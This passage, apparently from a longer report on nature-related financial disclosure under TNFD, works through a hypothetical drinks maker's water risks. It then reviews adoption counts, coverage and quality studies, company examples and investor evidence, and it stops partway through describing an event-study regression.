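The same move does not change the warming caused by the company's emissions. If half of the wet plant's emissions move with the production, the dry plant emits 15,000 tonnes and the wet one 5,000, so the total is still 20,000 tonnes. Suppose each tonne adds an amount of warming *k*. The total warming is then 20,000*k*, whichever plant the emissions come from. For water, suppose each cubic metre does an amount of harm *a* in the wet basin and *b* in the dry one. With 1 million cubic metres used in each basin, the harm is 1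 million × *a* + 1 million × *b*. Because *a* and *b* are different, the harm can't be worked out from the total of 2 million cubic metres alone. The real calculation is harder still, because *b* rises as the river gets lower.

Carbon totals leave out where the emissions occur. If only one of the two countries taxes emissions, a tonne there costs the company more, and an investor would want to know the split. But the tax doesn't change how much warming a tonne causes, so the total is still a correct measure of the company's contribution to warming.

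One possible fix is to weight the water before adding it up. Analysts who assess a product's environmental effects over its whole life already do this with a method called AWARE, which gives more weight to water from places where little remains after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. If a cubic metre from the dry basin counted 50 times as much as one from the wet basin, the company's weighted total would be 51 million, and moving production to the dry plant would raise it to 75.5 million. Weighting is useful for comparing products, but it would also let a company offset an overdrawn river in one country with savings in another, which does not help the people who live beside the overdrawn river.

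TNFD instead keeps the figures separate. Under its core metric for water from areas of scarcity, the drinks maker would report 1 million cubic metres. A company with several plants in similar basins, with similar effects, may combine their figures if reporting them separately would add no material information.

The team must also decide how far from the plant to look. ISSB's staff, in *Location-specific information about nature-related risks and opportunities* (2026), explain LEAP's "area of influence", which is often larger than the site. In their example, a company cools its machinery with river water. When water is scarce, the lower flow concentrates pollutants, and both the company and communities downstream lose clean water. The drinks maker's team therefore follows the river below the dry plant and finds a village whose shallow wells fail in dry years. It meets the village's water committee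 and judges that the plant's effect on the wells is material under the impact test (E4).

### From impact to disclosure

The Assess phase turns these findings into risks for the company. Suppose that about once in ten years a drought cuts the dry basin's supply by a quarter, from 20 million to 15 million cubic metres. Users normally draw 18 million, so even if they emptied the river they would be 3 million short, or a sixth. If the water authority cut every user's licence by a sixth, the dry plant would make a sixth fewer drinks and lose $10 million in sales. Averaged over ten years, this is $1 million a year. The same drought in the wet basin would leave 375 million cubic metres for users who want 25 million, so the wet plant would lose nothing.

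The team also finds that the company's risk register has a single entry for "water supply interruption", with a low score for the whole company (A2). Like the total, this score hides the dry plant's exposure because it also covers the safer wet plant. The team splits the entry in two and ranks drought at the dry plant first (A3). The risk is financially material because a lender would probably care about a $10 million fall in sales at a company with revenue of $120 million (A4).

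In the Prepare phase, managers decide to spend $4 million on equipment that cleans and reuses rinsing water (P1). They set a target of cutting the dry plant's draw from 1 million to 700,000 cubic metres a year by 2030 (P2). In a normal year the river would then keep 2.3 million cubic metres instead of 2 million. If the plant's licence were cut by a sixth in a drought, it could still draw about 833,000 cubic metres, more than it would need. The equipment uses electricity and adds 300 tonnes a year to the company's emissions, a trade-off that TNFD expects companies to report.

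The team then chooses what to publish (P3) and puts it in the annual report next to the climate disclosures (P4). An extract might read:

| Disclosure | Sample text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Governance C | The company met the water committee of the village below the dry plant twice this year. The committee has agreed to this description. |
| Strategy A | Drought or a tighter licence could restrict output at the dry plant. The plant reduces the flow on which the village's wells depend. |
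| Strategy B | The company will spend $4 million on water reuse. The equipment will add about 300 tonnes a year to its emissions. |
| Strategy D | The company has three priority locations: the dry plant (high water risk), the wet plant (two kilometres from a protected marsh) and the fields of its main sugar supplier (soil erosion). |
| Risk and impact management A(ii) | The company traced 60% of its sugar to known fields. It estimated the effects of the rest from regional averages. |
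| Metrics and targets A | The dry plant produces $60 million of revenue, half the company's total. A one-in-ten-year drought would cost about $10 million in sales. |
| Metrics and targets B | The dry plant drew 1 million m³ from a basin where users take 90% of the available water. The wet plant drew 1 million m³ from a basin where users take 5%. |
| Metrics and targets C | The company will cut the dry plant's draw to 700,000 m³ by 2030. |

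This gives a lender much more than "the company used 2 million cubic metres of water". The lender can look up the basin, ask about the licence and check next year's figure against the target. But several entries depend on the team's judgement. If the authority protected households and farms and stopped supplying factories, the dry plant could lose all its sales for as long as the ban lasted, up to $60 million in a year. The team could defend this assumption or the one it used, but this one would make the published figure six times higher. Including the wet plant was also a judgement, because the team found nothing material there and TNFD's wording leaves room to omit such a site.

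### Where the process breaks down

TNFD generally advises companies that lack information to start anyway and repeat the process. The team can go back to an earlier component when it learns something new, as the drinks maker did with the cooperative's fields, and it can add places and products each year. ISSB's staff point out that a company need not use every component. Repetition works well for gaps that the company can close with time and money, such as the glass bottles that the team postponed. Closing other gaps depends on people outside the company or on data that nobody has collected.

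Suppliers whose farms the company cannot trace are the most common example. The drinks maker does not know where the trader's 20,000 tonnes of sugar came from, and the trader may not know either, since sugar from many farms goes into one silo. If the regional average is 200 cubic metres of irrigation water per tonne, this sugar used about 4 million cubic metres, twice as much as both plants together. If individual farms range from no irrigation to 400 cubic metres per tonne, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 8 million. The largest figure in the company's assessment would also be the least certain, and the company could not identify which river the water came from.

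TNFD offers several options to a company that cannot identify the farm its goods come from. One is to identify a supply shed, a region the company can show the goods come from. ISSB quotes TNFD's advice that tracing a commodity to the landscape may be enough when farms there share the same problems. The company can also fall back on sector or country averages, but TNFD wants it to explain which ones it chose, combine several where possible, check them against local data and treat them as temporary.

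Even with these precautions, if the drinks maker persuaded the trader to buy only from farms without irrigation, its estimate would still be 4 million cubic metres. Banks and investors also cannot reliably compare a company that uses suppliers' own data with one that uses averages. Site-level data are scarcest in the sectors where nature matters most. ISSB's staff cite a study of global databases that found site-level information fairly available for mining and energy but very limited for farming, forestry and fishing.

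Global maps can mislead even when the company knows exactly where its sites are. National figures are often too coarse. ISSB's staff point out that a plant on the Colorado river and one on the St Lawrence face different water risks, although both rivers run through the United States. More detailed maps still need a cut-off distance. The wet plant is two kilometres from its marsh, so a company searching within five kilometres would call it sensitive and one searching within one kilometre would not. In *Ecologically sensitive areas*, WBCSD, a council of large companies, rates measuring such areas high for relevance and low for feasibility, and notes that the distance to use varies between rules.

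TNFD relies on each company to describe its method, and encourages companies to involve ecologists and local people and to become more precise over time. A reader could see that one company searched within five kilometres and another within one, but would have to redo the search to compare the results. Checking maps on the ground is easy for a company with two plants but expensive for one with two thousand shops.

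Scale is an even bigger problem for banks and investors. A bank with loans to 3,000 companies, each with its own sites and suppliers, could not run all sixteen components on every one. TNFD suggests setting the scope with cost and data in mind, and repeating LEAP across portfolios and types of asset. It also has separate guidance for financial institutions. The bank might use ENCORE to pick out 400 borrowers in industries that depend heavily on nature, then look at the sites of the 40 largest. Finance for Biodiversity Foundation (2024) describes ENCORE, IBAT and WWF's Biodiversity Risk Filter in its guide to measurement approaches.

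This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but the first step ignores location. ENCORE would give the drinks maker the same rating as a competitor with both plants in wet basins. If the drinks maker were too small to reach the final 40, the bank would not discover the difference. To do better, the bank needs its borrowers to publish their locations, so the quality of its assessment depends on the quality of the borrowers' own assessments. Investors told ISSB's staff that they use data from outside providers because companies disclose so little, and that this data is often not detailed enough.

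Some companies know their locations but would rather not publish them. The drinks maker may worry that a competitor will approach its sugar cooperative, and publishing the exact position of a rare orchid or a rhino could help thieves and poachers. TNFD addresses this only indirectly. Strategy D sets no required level of detail, so the company could name the district and leave out the cooperative's name, provided it explained how and why it had grouped its locations. TNFD's annex mentions an exemption for commercially sensitive information, but it applies to metrics. Naming the river basin usually gives an investor enough to check a water risk, but it would not be enough for the wet plant, because the basin is healthy and the plant is on the list only because of a marsh two kilometres away.

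## What counts of published reports show

Growing numbers of companies have signed up to TNFD and published reports despite these difficulties. TNFD counts adopters and reporters separately. Adopters have publicly committed to report in line with the recommendations, while reporters have already published something that matches at least part of them.

| Date | Adopters | Reporters |
|---|---|---|
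| January 2024 | 320 | no count |
| Late 2024 | 502 | no count |
| July 2025 | 620 | over 500 |
| November 2025 | 733 | over 500 |
| September 2026 | 802 | over 1,000, in 56 countries and regions |
| October 2026 | over 830 | no newer count |

The counts up to July 2025 come from TNFD's first annual status report (TNFD, 2025). The November count comes from *Future Prospects of the TNFD*, by TNFD's chief executive (Goldner, 2026). It was 46% higher than the total at the UN biodiversity summit a year earlier, according to edie's *More than 700 companies adopting TNFD recommendations*. The September 2026 counts come from TNFD's second status report, which Sustainability Online's *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations* (2026) summarises. The latest count of adopters comes from *Over 830 firms and investors have now committed to disclosing nature risks* (Holder, 2026).

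The number of adopters rose by about 13% between November 2025 and October 2026, a sharp slowdown, while the number of reporters doubled. Interest may not have been fading, since a company can report without signing anything. By September 2026 there were about 200 more reporters than adopters, so at least that many organisations had reported without becoming adopters.

A company can count as a reporter after disclosing very little. BusinessGreen's *TNFD* (2026) describes the thousand as having published "some level" of aligned disclosure, which could be one of the 14 recommended disclosures. As worded, the count could also include a company that reported once and then stopped.

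### Which items companies cover

Coverage means whether a report contains anything on an item, however thin. Judging the quality of that content requires a close reading of the reports. To measure coverage in 2025, TNFD combined three sources with very different standards.

TNFD's own survey produced the figures most favourable to companies. Some 850 organisations responded in June and July 2025, and the figures on the 14 disclosures are based on 182 of those responses. These figures reflect what companies believe about their own reports.

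In an independent analysis, the data company Neural Alpha searched 1.4 million documents from 7,000 companies, mostly large firms, and found that 1,500 of the companies mentioned TNFD. An AI classifier then picked out 542 that were intentionally using the recommendations, and a language model checked their documents against more than 30 prompts. Neural Alpha tested the prompts on 30 companies whose reporting status it knew, and checked some of the results by hand.

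The third source was CDP, which matched its questionnaires on water, forests and plastics to TNFD's items and credited a company with an item if it met at least one of the matching criteria. A company could therefore score well without knowing about TNFD.

The table gives the percentage of companies that covered each item. All three sources leave out companies that covered none.

| Disclosure | Survey (182) | AI scan (542) | CDP (7,876) | Range |
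|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance A: board oversight | 82 | 72 | 63 | 63–82 |
| Governance B: management's role | 73 | 83 | 71 | 71–83 |
| Governance C: human rights and engagement | 67 | 70 | 66 | 66–70 |
| Strategy A: issues found | 82 | 81 | 54 | 54–82 |
| Strategy B: effects on the business | 63 | 77 | 55 | 55–77 |
| Strategy C: scenarios | 53 | 55 | 60 | 53–60 |
| Strategy D: priority locations | 63 | 47 | 53 | 47–63 |
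| Risk and impact management A(i): own operations | 78 | 82 | 80 | 78–82 |
| Risk and impact management A(ii): value chain | 63 | 59 | 90 | 59–90 |
| Risk and impact management B: managing issues | 66 | 90 | 52 | 52–90 |
| Risk and impact management C: general risk process | 60 | 82 | 48 | 48–82 |
| Metrics and targets A: risk and opportunity | 64 | 45 | 44 | 44–64 |
| Metrics and targets B: dependencies and impacts | 61 | 57 | 72 | 57–72 |
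| Metrics and targets C: targets | 51 | 44 | 42 | 42–51 |

Companies report on governance and risk management more often than on scenarios, locations and most of the metrics. In the AI scan, Strategy C, Strategy D and the three metrics items average 50%, against 77% for the other nine. These five items also trail in the other two sources, by about 12 points in the survey and 10 in the CDP data. They are the items where TNFD had to replace climate content or where a company needs facts about particular places. The exception is Metrics and targets B, which scores high in the CDP data because CDP asks companies for the figures in its water questionnaire.

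New items were not necessarily hard to report. For example, at least two-thirds of companies in every source covered Governance C, probably because many large firms already had a human rights policy.

The survey showed more disclosure than the scan on two important measures. Among survey respondents, 63% believed they had reported priority locations and 36% believed they had covered all 14 items. The scan found locations in 47% of its companies and full coverage in 11%. The samples differ, so some of the gap may be real, but companies overrating their own reports would produce the same pattern. The scan seems to overcount elsewhere. It credited 90% of companies with explaining how they manage nature-related issues, while only 66% of survey respondents claimed to have done so. A language model looking for relevant statements may well accept a general paragraph on risk management that the company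 itself would not have counted.

Financial institutions account for part of the lag. They were the largest industry group in the scan, with 126 companies, but only 32% covered locations and 22% covered targets. A bank depends on its borrowers for both. Without financial institutions, coverage rises to about 51% for locations and 50% for targets, still far below coverage of the governance items.

The scan also allows a rough check on whether adopters keep their promises to report. TNFD estimated in 2025 that several hundred companies were using its recommendations without having become adopters. If at least 200 of the 542 companies in the scan were in this group, then the scan found at most about 340 of the 620 adopters, and the other 280 or so either had not yet reported or were too small for it to cover. Few of these were late, because adopters can start with any financial year from 2024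 to 2027. Nobody can judge completion, the third test of portability, until those deadlines pass.

### Why the average fell

In 2025 the average reporting company covered 8.7 of the 14 items. In 2026 the average fell slightly but stayed above eight, according to Sustainability Online. TNFD had advised companies to start small and expand, so the average ought to have gone up.

The number of reporters doubled, and inexperienced newcomers may have pulled the average down. For example, there might have been 500 returning reporters and 500 new ones. If the returning companies still covered 8.7 items on average and the overall average fell to 8.4, the newcomers averaged 8.1. If the returning companies improved to 9.2, the newcomers averaged 7.6. Even an overall average of 8.1 would require no decline among returning companies if newcomers averaged 7.5. Averages like these are not unusual. Based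 on the sum of the scan's item scores, North American companies covered about 7.9 items in 2025 and those in Asia and the Pacific about 10.0, so a modest shift in where reporters come from could also move the overall average.

TNFD also found some direct evidence that disclosure increases over time, and more than 100 organisations have now published a third annual report. But these are only about a tenth of all reporters, and companies that report for three years were probably keener from the start. Most of the 2025 group were also in their first or second year, so the dilution explanation holds only if later beginners were weaker than earlier ones. That is plausible, because enthusiasts tend to go first.

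A change in measurement could also explain the fall in the average from 8.7 to something above eight. TNFD does not state how it calculated 8.7, and adding up the item scores gives 9.3 for the survey, 9.4 for the AI scan and 8.5 for CDP. The difference between the scan and CDP is larger than the whole fall, so using slightly more CDP data in 2026 could have lowered the average without any company changing its report. However, TNFD said it meant to repeat the 2025 method as closely as possible.

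Some companies may also have cut back. Engageability's *Key Findings of the TNFD Study 2025* (2025) tracks the 100 largest Swiss companies, so newcomers cannot dilute the results. It found slightly fewer companies with nature targets in 2025 than in 2024, which it attributes partly to targets that expired in 2025 and that companies had not yet replaced.

Dilution is the most likely explanation, but to confirm this, TNFD would need to publish separate averages for new and returning reporters, or follow a fixed group. TCFD's final review followed a fixed group of 1,365 companies that had reported in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022 (Morrison, 2023, *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update*), so a rise in the average meant that the same companies had disclosed more.

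### Is nature reporting ahead of early climate reporting?

TNFD believes the four-pillar template can be reused. It points out that 75% to 87% of organizations reporting on nature, depending on the source, covered at least five of its disclosure items in 2025. In the 2020 financial year, only 18% of the companies TCFD reviewed covered at least five of its climate disclosure items.

The two percentages have different denominators. TNFD counted only companies that had covered at least one item, while TCFD counted every company in its sample, including those that had covered none. ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks* reports that 64% of TCFD's companies covered at least one item in 2020 and 90% did in 2022. Dividing TCFD's figures by those shares makes them comparable with TNFD's.

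| | Climate, 2020 | Climate, 2022 | Nature, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered at least five items, whole sample | 18% | 58% | no figure |
| Covered at least five items, among reporters | 28% | 64% | 75–87% |
| Average items covered, whole sample | 3.2 of 11 | 5.3 of 11 | no figure |
| Average items covered, among reporters | 5.0 of 11 (45%) | 5.9 of 11 (54%) | 8.7 of 14 (62%) |

TNFD's lead is smaller after the correction, but it remains. Reporting five of 14 items is easier than reporting five of 11, but the averages in the last row account for that, and nature is still ahead. TNFD's comparison also gave climate more time, since it set reports from less than two years after TNFD's recommendations against climate reports for a year that ended more than three years after TCFD's. Accounting Today's *Climate-related disclosures on the rise, but not enough* gives an average of 1.4 climate items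 for the 2017 financial year.

The correction cannot fix the difference in how the taskforces chose their companies. TCFD reviewed the disclosures of large companies in eight industries, whether or not they were trying to follow its recommendations. TNFD's scan kept only companies that had set out to use its recommendations, and these would tend to cover more of them. If the scan had counted all 7,000 companies it started with, the 542 users would be about 8%, the share covering at least five items would be about 7%, and the average would be about 0.7 items per company. On that basis, nature disclosure in 2025 was well behind climate disclosure in 2020 and also behind its 2017 level.

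That is too harsh, because the scan skipped any company that published relevant information without mentioning TNFD, whereas TCFD's reviewers gave credit for that kind of disclosure. The CDP data tend to be too generous. By CDP's measure, about 5,900 companies covered at least five items, or 48% of the 12,248 that completed its full questionnaire. But those companies were answering direct questions, often because a customer or investor had asked them to, and one answer could earn an item. The result therefore depends on the measure. Companies that chose to use TNFD covered more of its recommended disclosures, and did so sooner, than the average large company did with TCFD's. It is unknown whether companies in general are ahead on nature.

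Counts of supporters do not settle the question either. TCFD had more than 4,800 supporters by late 2023, but Morrison notes that they included regulators and government bodies. They had also pledged support for the recommendations, whereas TNFD's adopters commit to report.

### Did companies reuse their climate text?

TNFD attributes the quick start partly to the resemblance between the two templates, which let companies use their climate reporting teams, and partly to measures that companies already reported to bodies such as CDP and GRI. Among survey respondents that had published nature disclosures, 78% had combined them with climate reporting and only 17% had produced a separate TNFD report.

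Nature reporting is strong on the items where climate text would be easiest to adapt. A company that already had a paragraph on its board's sustainability committee could add "and nature" and earn credit for Governance A, but it could not reuse a target for cutting carbon as a target for a river. In TCFD's 2022 sample, targets were slightly more common than descriptions of board oversight, at 66% against 64%, according to ESG Today. In TNFD's scan, targets came last at 44%, while board oversight was at 72%.

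This evidence is circumstantial. Settling the matter would require comparing each company's nature text with its earlier climate text, which a count of items does not do. Reuse is not always a bad sign. If the committee does oversee both subjects, the added words are accurate, and saving companies effort was one reason for keeping the template. But a count of items scores a committee that spends an afternoon on water shortages the same as one that has only had two words added to its terms of reference.

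### Whole markets

The thousand reporters are few relative to the markets they come from. *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report* (Morrison, 2025) cites research by the G&A Institute on the Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed companies in the United States, the world's largest stock market. Of those that publish sustainability reports, 1% applied TNFD, or around ten companies. The share was 2% in the S&P 500 and below 1% in the smaller half of the Russell 1000.

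Yet American companies are also the largest national group in the CDP data, at roughly 1,500, or 19% of the total. They had water or forest information that fitted TNFD's items but did not use its name. Bloomberg's data show the same pattern worldwide. Of the nearly 17,000 companies it covers, more than 40% reported a figure for waste, and a similar share did so for water. Companies usually measure both, often because a regulator requires it, whereas TNFD concedes that few report the land they occupy or convert.

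In Switzerland, nature reporting became more common without more companies citing TNFD. Engageability found that only eight of the 100 largest companies reported nothing on nature in 2025, down from 18 a year earlier, while the number citing TNFD stayed at 15.

Eco-Business' *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks* reports that about a tenth of companies in South Korea's main KOSPI index disclose their dependence and impact on nature, mostly with little measurable detail. Eco-Business' *Half of Asia-Pacific's top firms see nature as a business issue* covers a National University of Singapore study that used a less demanding measure, whether firms see nature as a business issue at all. Half did, and one in five made it a priority.

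The highest figure for a large group comes from EY's *Lack of detailed reporting on businesses’ nature impacts may slow global action* (2025), which found that 26% of 435 companies disclosed in line with TNFD, although 93% mentioned nature somewhere. EY has a seat on the taskforce. The companies were worth a combined total of more than $50 trillion, so they were mostly very large, and such firms have more staff and face more pressure to report than the typical listed company.

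Reporting companies are also concentrated by region. In the AI scan, 301 companies came from Asia and the Pacific and 170 from Europe, together about 85% of the regional total of 553. TNFD does not explain why this total differs from the scan's 542. North America had 45, Latin America and the Caribbean 25, and Africa and the Middle East 12. Japan has more adopters than any other country. WWF Japan found 65 Japanese companies that published aligned disclosures in 2024.

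TNFD's co-chair David Craig credits a Japanese ethos of harmony with nature for the country's lead in adopting the framework, according to Eco-Business' *‘Harmony with nature’ ethos helps Japan lead uptake of nature-risk reporting framework*. Organisation may matter at least as much. A committee of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, helps run TNFD's Japanese consultation group with an insurer and a bank that both have seats on the taskforce. Japan's government also helps fund TNFD. If a push from peers and officials explains the lead, other countries could copy it more easily than a national ethos.

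### What volunteers cannot show

TNFD's coverage figures all come from companies that chose to take part, so they are of limited use to a government deciding whether to make the template compulsory. A company is more likely to volunteer if it already has the data, has little to hide, or has customers who ask for it. The volunteers' coverage probably overstates what other companies could do next year, but it might understate what they would do under a legal duty with auditors checking, since a volunteer can leave items out without consequences.

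Researchers also cannot tell from voluntary reports what TNFD caused. A company that had already measured its water use for a decade before presenting the figure under Metrics and targets B still counts as a TNFD reporter. To isolate the template's effect, a researcher would need to compare its users with similar companies that did not use it, or compare firms just above and just below the size threshold in a country that made it compulsory for larger firms.

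The gaps are largest where the information would be most useful. Scores are low when assessors choose the companies instead of relying on volunteers. The average was 17 out of 100 across the 750 companies in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *From laggards to leaders* (2026). Few of the volunteers are in farming, where location matters so much. The scan found 57 companies in agriculture, food and drink worldwide, and about 31 of them had disclosed anything about priority locations.

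## What close reading shows about quality and effects

A lender cannot tell from coverage counts whether a report's text would help with a decision. Several groups have therefore read reports and graded them against what TNFD asked for. Their scores cannot sensibly be averaged because each group used its own sample and scale, but they all found the reports much thinner than the coverage figures suggest.

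### Scenario analysis

Strategy C covers how a company's strategy would hold up in different scenarios. For *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice*, a study from Lancaster University's Pentland Centre, Ciftci and Pollard (2026) collected 478 TNFD reports published between March 2022 and June 2026 and found nature scenarios in 127 of them (27%). They closely read the 29 they thought strongest and studied four of those in depth: Norinchukin Bank, the insurer Dai-ichi Life, the paper maker Oji and the power company Kyuden.

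The 27% is about half the 55% that TNFD's AI scan counted as covering the same item in 2025. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the Lancaster collection includes reports from before the final recommendations. Looser counting by the AI scan could explain the rest. For example, a language model might misclassify a paragraph about a climate scenario as one about a nature scenario.

TNFD arranges its four default storylines in a grid. The deterioration of ecosystem services determines the physical risk, and the alignment of markets, governments and other forces determines the transition risk, meaning the risk from changes in policy, demand or technology:

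| | Forces closely aligned | Forces poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate deterioration | Ahead of the game | Back of the list |
| Severe deterioration | Go fast or go home | Sand in the gears |

TNFD (2023) also published a worksheet for running the exercise as a workshop. Managers choose the driving forces that matter most to them, such as whether one ecosystem suffers or several. They place the business or a single facility along the two axes, read the matching storyline, and then identify high-level business decisions.

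The invented drinks maker might test its dry plant against the two severe storylines. In "Go fast or go home", the water authority cuts licences quickly as the river shrinks. In "Sand in the gears", the authority hesitates, users drain the river and the village's wells fail. The managers could then ask whether their $4 million of recycling equipment makes sense in both storylines, or whether to move production to the wet plant.

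Ciftci and Pollard found that too many companies restated goals they already had, which gave the impression that they were repurposing existing activities to meet a new reporting requirement. A drinks maker doing this would describe two scenarios and conclude that its existing water target suited both. The link from scenarios to management decisions was often unclear, though Ciftci and Pollard attributed this partly to how new the practice is.

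Companies also tended to extend a climate scenario instead of building one for nature. This is more direct evidence that they reused climate work than a count of items. Standard climate scenarios leave out land-use change, pollution and the decline of pollinators, so a fruit grower that relied on one could declare its strategy resilient without considering whether its crops would be pollinated.

Ciftci and Pollard see a shortage of people inside companies who can interpret data as a bigger problem than missing data, which they think may no longer prevent detailed work on particular places. That would be encouraging, because companies can train or hire people. But the diagnosis comes from 29 reports chosen for their strength, and the other 98 reports with scenarios are presumably weaker.

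### Coverage and alignment

EY scored its 435 companies on coverage and alignment. Alignment reflects how much detail a company gives and how closely that matches what TNFD asked for. The last column below divides alignment by coverage. If omitted items scored zero for alignment, the result roughly measures how complete the disclosures were where companies made them.

| Pillar | Coverage | Alignment | Alignment ÷ coverage |
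|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 87% | 31% | 36% |
| Strategy | 72% | 23% | 32% |
| Metrics and targets | 76% | 22% | 29% |

Governance ranks first among the four pillars, as it did in TNFD's own counts, but its lead in quality is small. Companies gave only about a third of the governance information TNFD wanted, though they need no ecological data to describe how often the board discusses water or who reports to whom. The difficulty of measuring nature therefore can't fully explain the thin reports. Some of the thinness comes from the template itself, or from how little effort companies put into filling it in, and would probably recur if the template were used for another subject.

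EY describes its headline figure of 26% as the share of companies whose reporting aligns with TNFD, but it may be an average alignment score, because 26% is also among the average scores for the pillars. If so, it doesn't mean that a quarter of companies report well.

EY's scores could be biased in either direction. EY sells sustainability services, so it gains if companies conclude that their reports need work. But it chose companies partly for their experience of sustainability reporting, and most had a grade of B- or better from CDP, which should have raised the scores. EY teams scored the reports against criteria developed in-house, which makes the exercise hard for an outsider to repeat. EY's *How can reporting shape a nature-positive future?* adds that some companies may be withholding plans for fear of lawsuits or competitors, so a thin report doesn't always mean that the company has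 done little.

Financial institutions scored even lower. EY's *How FIs are faring with the finalized TNFD recommendations* gives their disclosures an average quality score of 18%. Banks scored higher than insurers and asset managers, and private equity firms scored far lower.

Other reviews found similar weaknesses. *Mind the Gap?!* (von Zedlitz, 2023) used text analysis on the reports of 359 large European companies just before TNFD finished its work, and found that they lacked figures, detail and clear targets. Altiorem's *State of nature-related disclosures* summarises a review of firms in eight high-risk sectors, in which only a few came close to full alignment and the largest gaps were in risk management and targets. The European companies are a useful baseline because they wrote without the final TNFD text. Companies that had it two years later were still weakest on measurement.

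### Locations in 65 Japanese reports

In the peer-reviewed article *A golden opportunity*, Crona, Polasky and colleagues (2026) argue that to judge a company's effect on nature, a reader needs to know where it operates, what it does there and how much, so a list of sites is not enough. Seven of the eight leading European companies they examined, all in sectors that TNFD treats as priorities, listed biodiversity as a material topic, but most ranked it near the bottom. One property company ranked biodiversity high for new buildings and very low for the ones it already ran.

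Peer-reviewed research has hardly begun to check whether TNFD reports give those three facts. The most detailed evidence comes from the conservation organisation WWF Japan, for which Koike (2025), in *Japanese Companies’ Trends in TNFD Disclosures 2024*, graded the TNFD reports that 65 Japanese companies had published by the end of 2024. Koike left out banks and service companies, and gave each report up to four stars on several points:

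| Stars | Locations: own operations | Locations: value chain | Avoiding and reducing harm | Engagement with affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 25 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Two | 19 | 25 | 38 | 16 |
| One | 17 | 19 | 10 | 46 |
| None | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

To earn four stars for its own operations under Koike's standard, a company had to work out its dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities, and then disclose both its material and its sensitive locations. One company in 65 did so. In TNFD's scan, 47% of companies counted as covering priority locations. The two figures are compatible because Koike's standard is stricter, requiring the analysis behind the list of locations as well as the list. A lender needs that analysis to know why a site is on the list.

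Companies knew where their own factories were and could place them on the maps in IBAT or Aqueduct. Koike points out that this is only a start. A factory next to the habitat of a rare species appears as a risk on the map, but the company still has to find out whether anything it does affects the species. On suppliers, 28 of the 65 reports earned one star or none, mostly because they relied on industry averages from tools such as ENCORE. Only 12 named priority locations more specific than a country or broad region and analysed what happened there.

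The result on materiality is worse, because missing data cannot explain it. TNFD's first general requirement is that a company state which materiality test it used, which takes one sentence. Of the 65 companies, 52 did not do this, 11 said they used both the financial and impact tests, and two said they used only the financial test. TNFD's compromise on materiality depends on this statement. Without it, a lender comparing two breweries cannot tell whether an impact missing from a report did not occur, was immaterial to investors or was never considered.

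### A strong report and a thin one

Sumitomo Forestry, the company with four stars, manages forests and sells timber and houses. Its report has a map that shows financially significant and ecologically sensitive sites in different colours, and gives the criteria for each. A site is financially significant if ENCORE rates at least one of its dependencies or impacts very high, it accounts for at least 10% of the sales or transactions of its business, and the company would struggle to replace it within a year. To identify sensitive sites, the company scores each site from 1 to 5 on TNFD's five criteria and selects those with an average of 4 or more.

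Because Sumitomo Forestry published these rules, outsiders can find fault with them. TNFD treats a site as sensitive if it meets any one of the five criteria. The company averages the scores instead, so a forest with the top score of 5 for biodiversity and 3 for each of the other criteria gets 3.4 and drops off the list. The 10% rule could also exclude a small site that does serious damage. The report graded best on locations may therefore omit places that TNFD wanted to see. It earned only two stars for its value chain and was one of the 52 that did not state a materiality test.

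Kao, which makes detergents and cosmetics, was stronger on suppliers. It buys palm oil, which often comes from cleared forest or drained peat. Kao publishes a list and map of the mills it buys from, the share of its oil that it can trace to a mill and to a farm, and the results of checks on its ban on deforestation. It also reports how many complaints it has received from small farmers in Indonesia and how it responded. Because Kao names the mills, a campaigner could use satellite images to check the forest around them, which would be much harder if Kao published only a purchasing policy.

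Sekisui House, a housebuilder, also earned three stars for its value chain. The company says in its disclosure that it has left further priority locations, in its direct operations and its purchases of materials other than wood, for later analysis. TNFD recommends this kind of gradual start, and readers can at least see what is missing.

Denso, one of the world's largest makers of car parts, had a much thinner report. It received one star on each of the four points in the table and did not state a test of materiality. For its own operations, one star means that Denso had begun an assessment or named the activities it would assess. Two stars would have required it to identify its main sites and analyse, at least partly, how they depend on nature and affect it. For suppliers, two stars would have required Denso to begin tracing materials and name possible priority areas, if only by country.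 Denso gave at least one example of reducing harm, but made no commitment that Koike could link to impacts the company had identified. Its one star for engagement reflects support for international human rights standards, which all 65 companies expressed.

A lender could learn from Denso's report that the company has started to think about nature, but not which river or mining region to ask about. The grades date from the first full year after TNFD's final text, and Koike intended them as guidance rather than a ranking. Even so, TNFD counts Denso and Sumitomo Forestry as one reporter each in its total.

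### Scores for what companies do

The World Benchmarking Alliance's 2026 Nature Benchmark scores 750 companies, whether or not they use TNFD, against what they would need to do to halt and reverse nature loss. The average score was 17 out of 100, but scores varied widely. A group of mostly private companies scored close to zero, about two-thirds of all the companies scored between 10 and 30, and roughly a tenth scored between 30 and 60.

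Only 14% of the companies quantified and disclosed their dependence on nature, which is consistent with TNFD's 14 core metrics, none of which measures a dependency. Each indicator in the benchmark is now met by at least one company, which was not true in the previous edition, so each can be met individually. No company came close to meeting them all.

The World Benchmarking Alliance credits European regulation with the concentration of leading companies in Europe. This is plausible, and the Alliance also noticed that American companies had slipped relative to others. But it campaigns for stronger rules, and its scores depend partly on what companies publish. Private companies have fewer duties to publish, so some that scored near zero may be doing more than outsiders can see.

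### What investors did

The best evidence on investors comes from share prices. Garel, Romec and colleagues (2023), in *Do Investors Care About Biodiversity?*, studied 2,106 listed companies in 34 countries. They used estimates of each company's biodiversity footprint from a data provider, Iceberg Data Lab, which express damage as an area. Destroying all the native biodiversity on 100 square kilometres gives a footprint of 100, and so does halving it on 200. TNFD decided against using a single unit of this kind. The footprint covers land use, greenhouse gases, and water and air pollution, so it would miss the drinks maker's overdrawn river.

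The study compared companies with footprints above and below the median, over the three days before an event and the three days starting with it:

daily return = β × (large footprint × after the event) + company effect + day effect + error

The company effect removes anything constant about a company during those days, and the day effect removes market-wide movements. β is then the extra daily gain or loss for companies with large footprints after the event.

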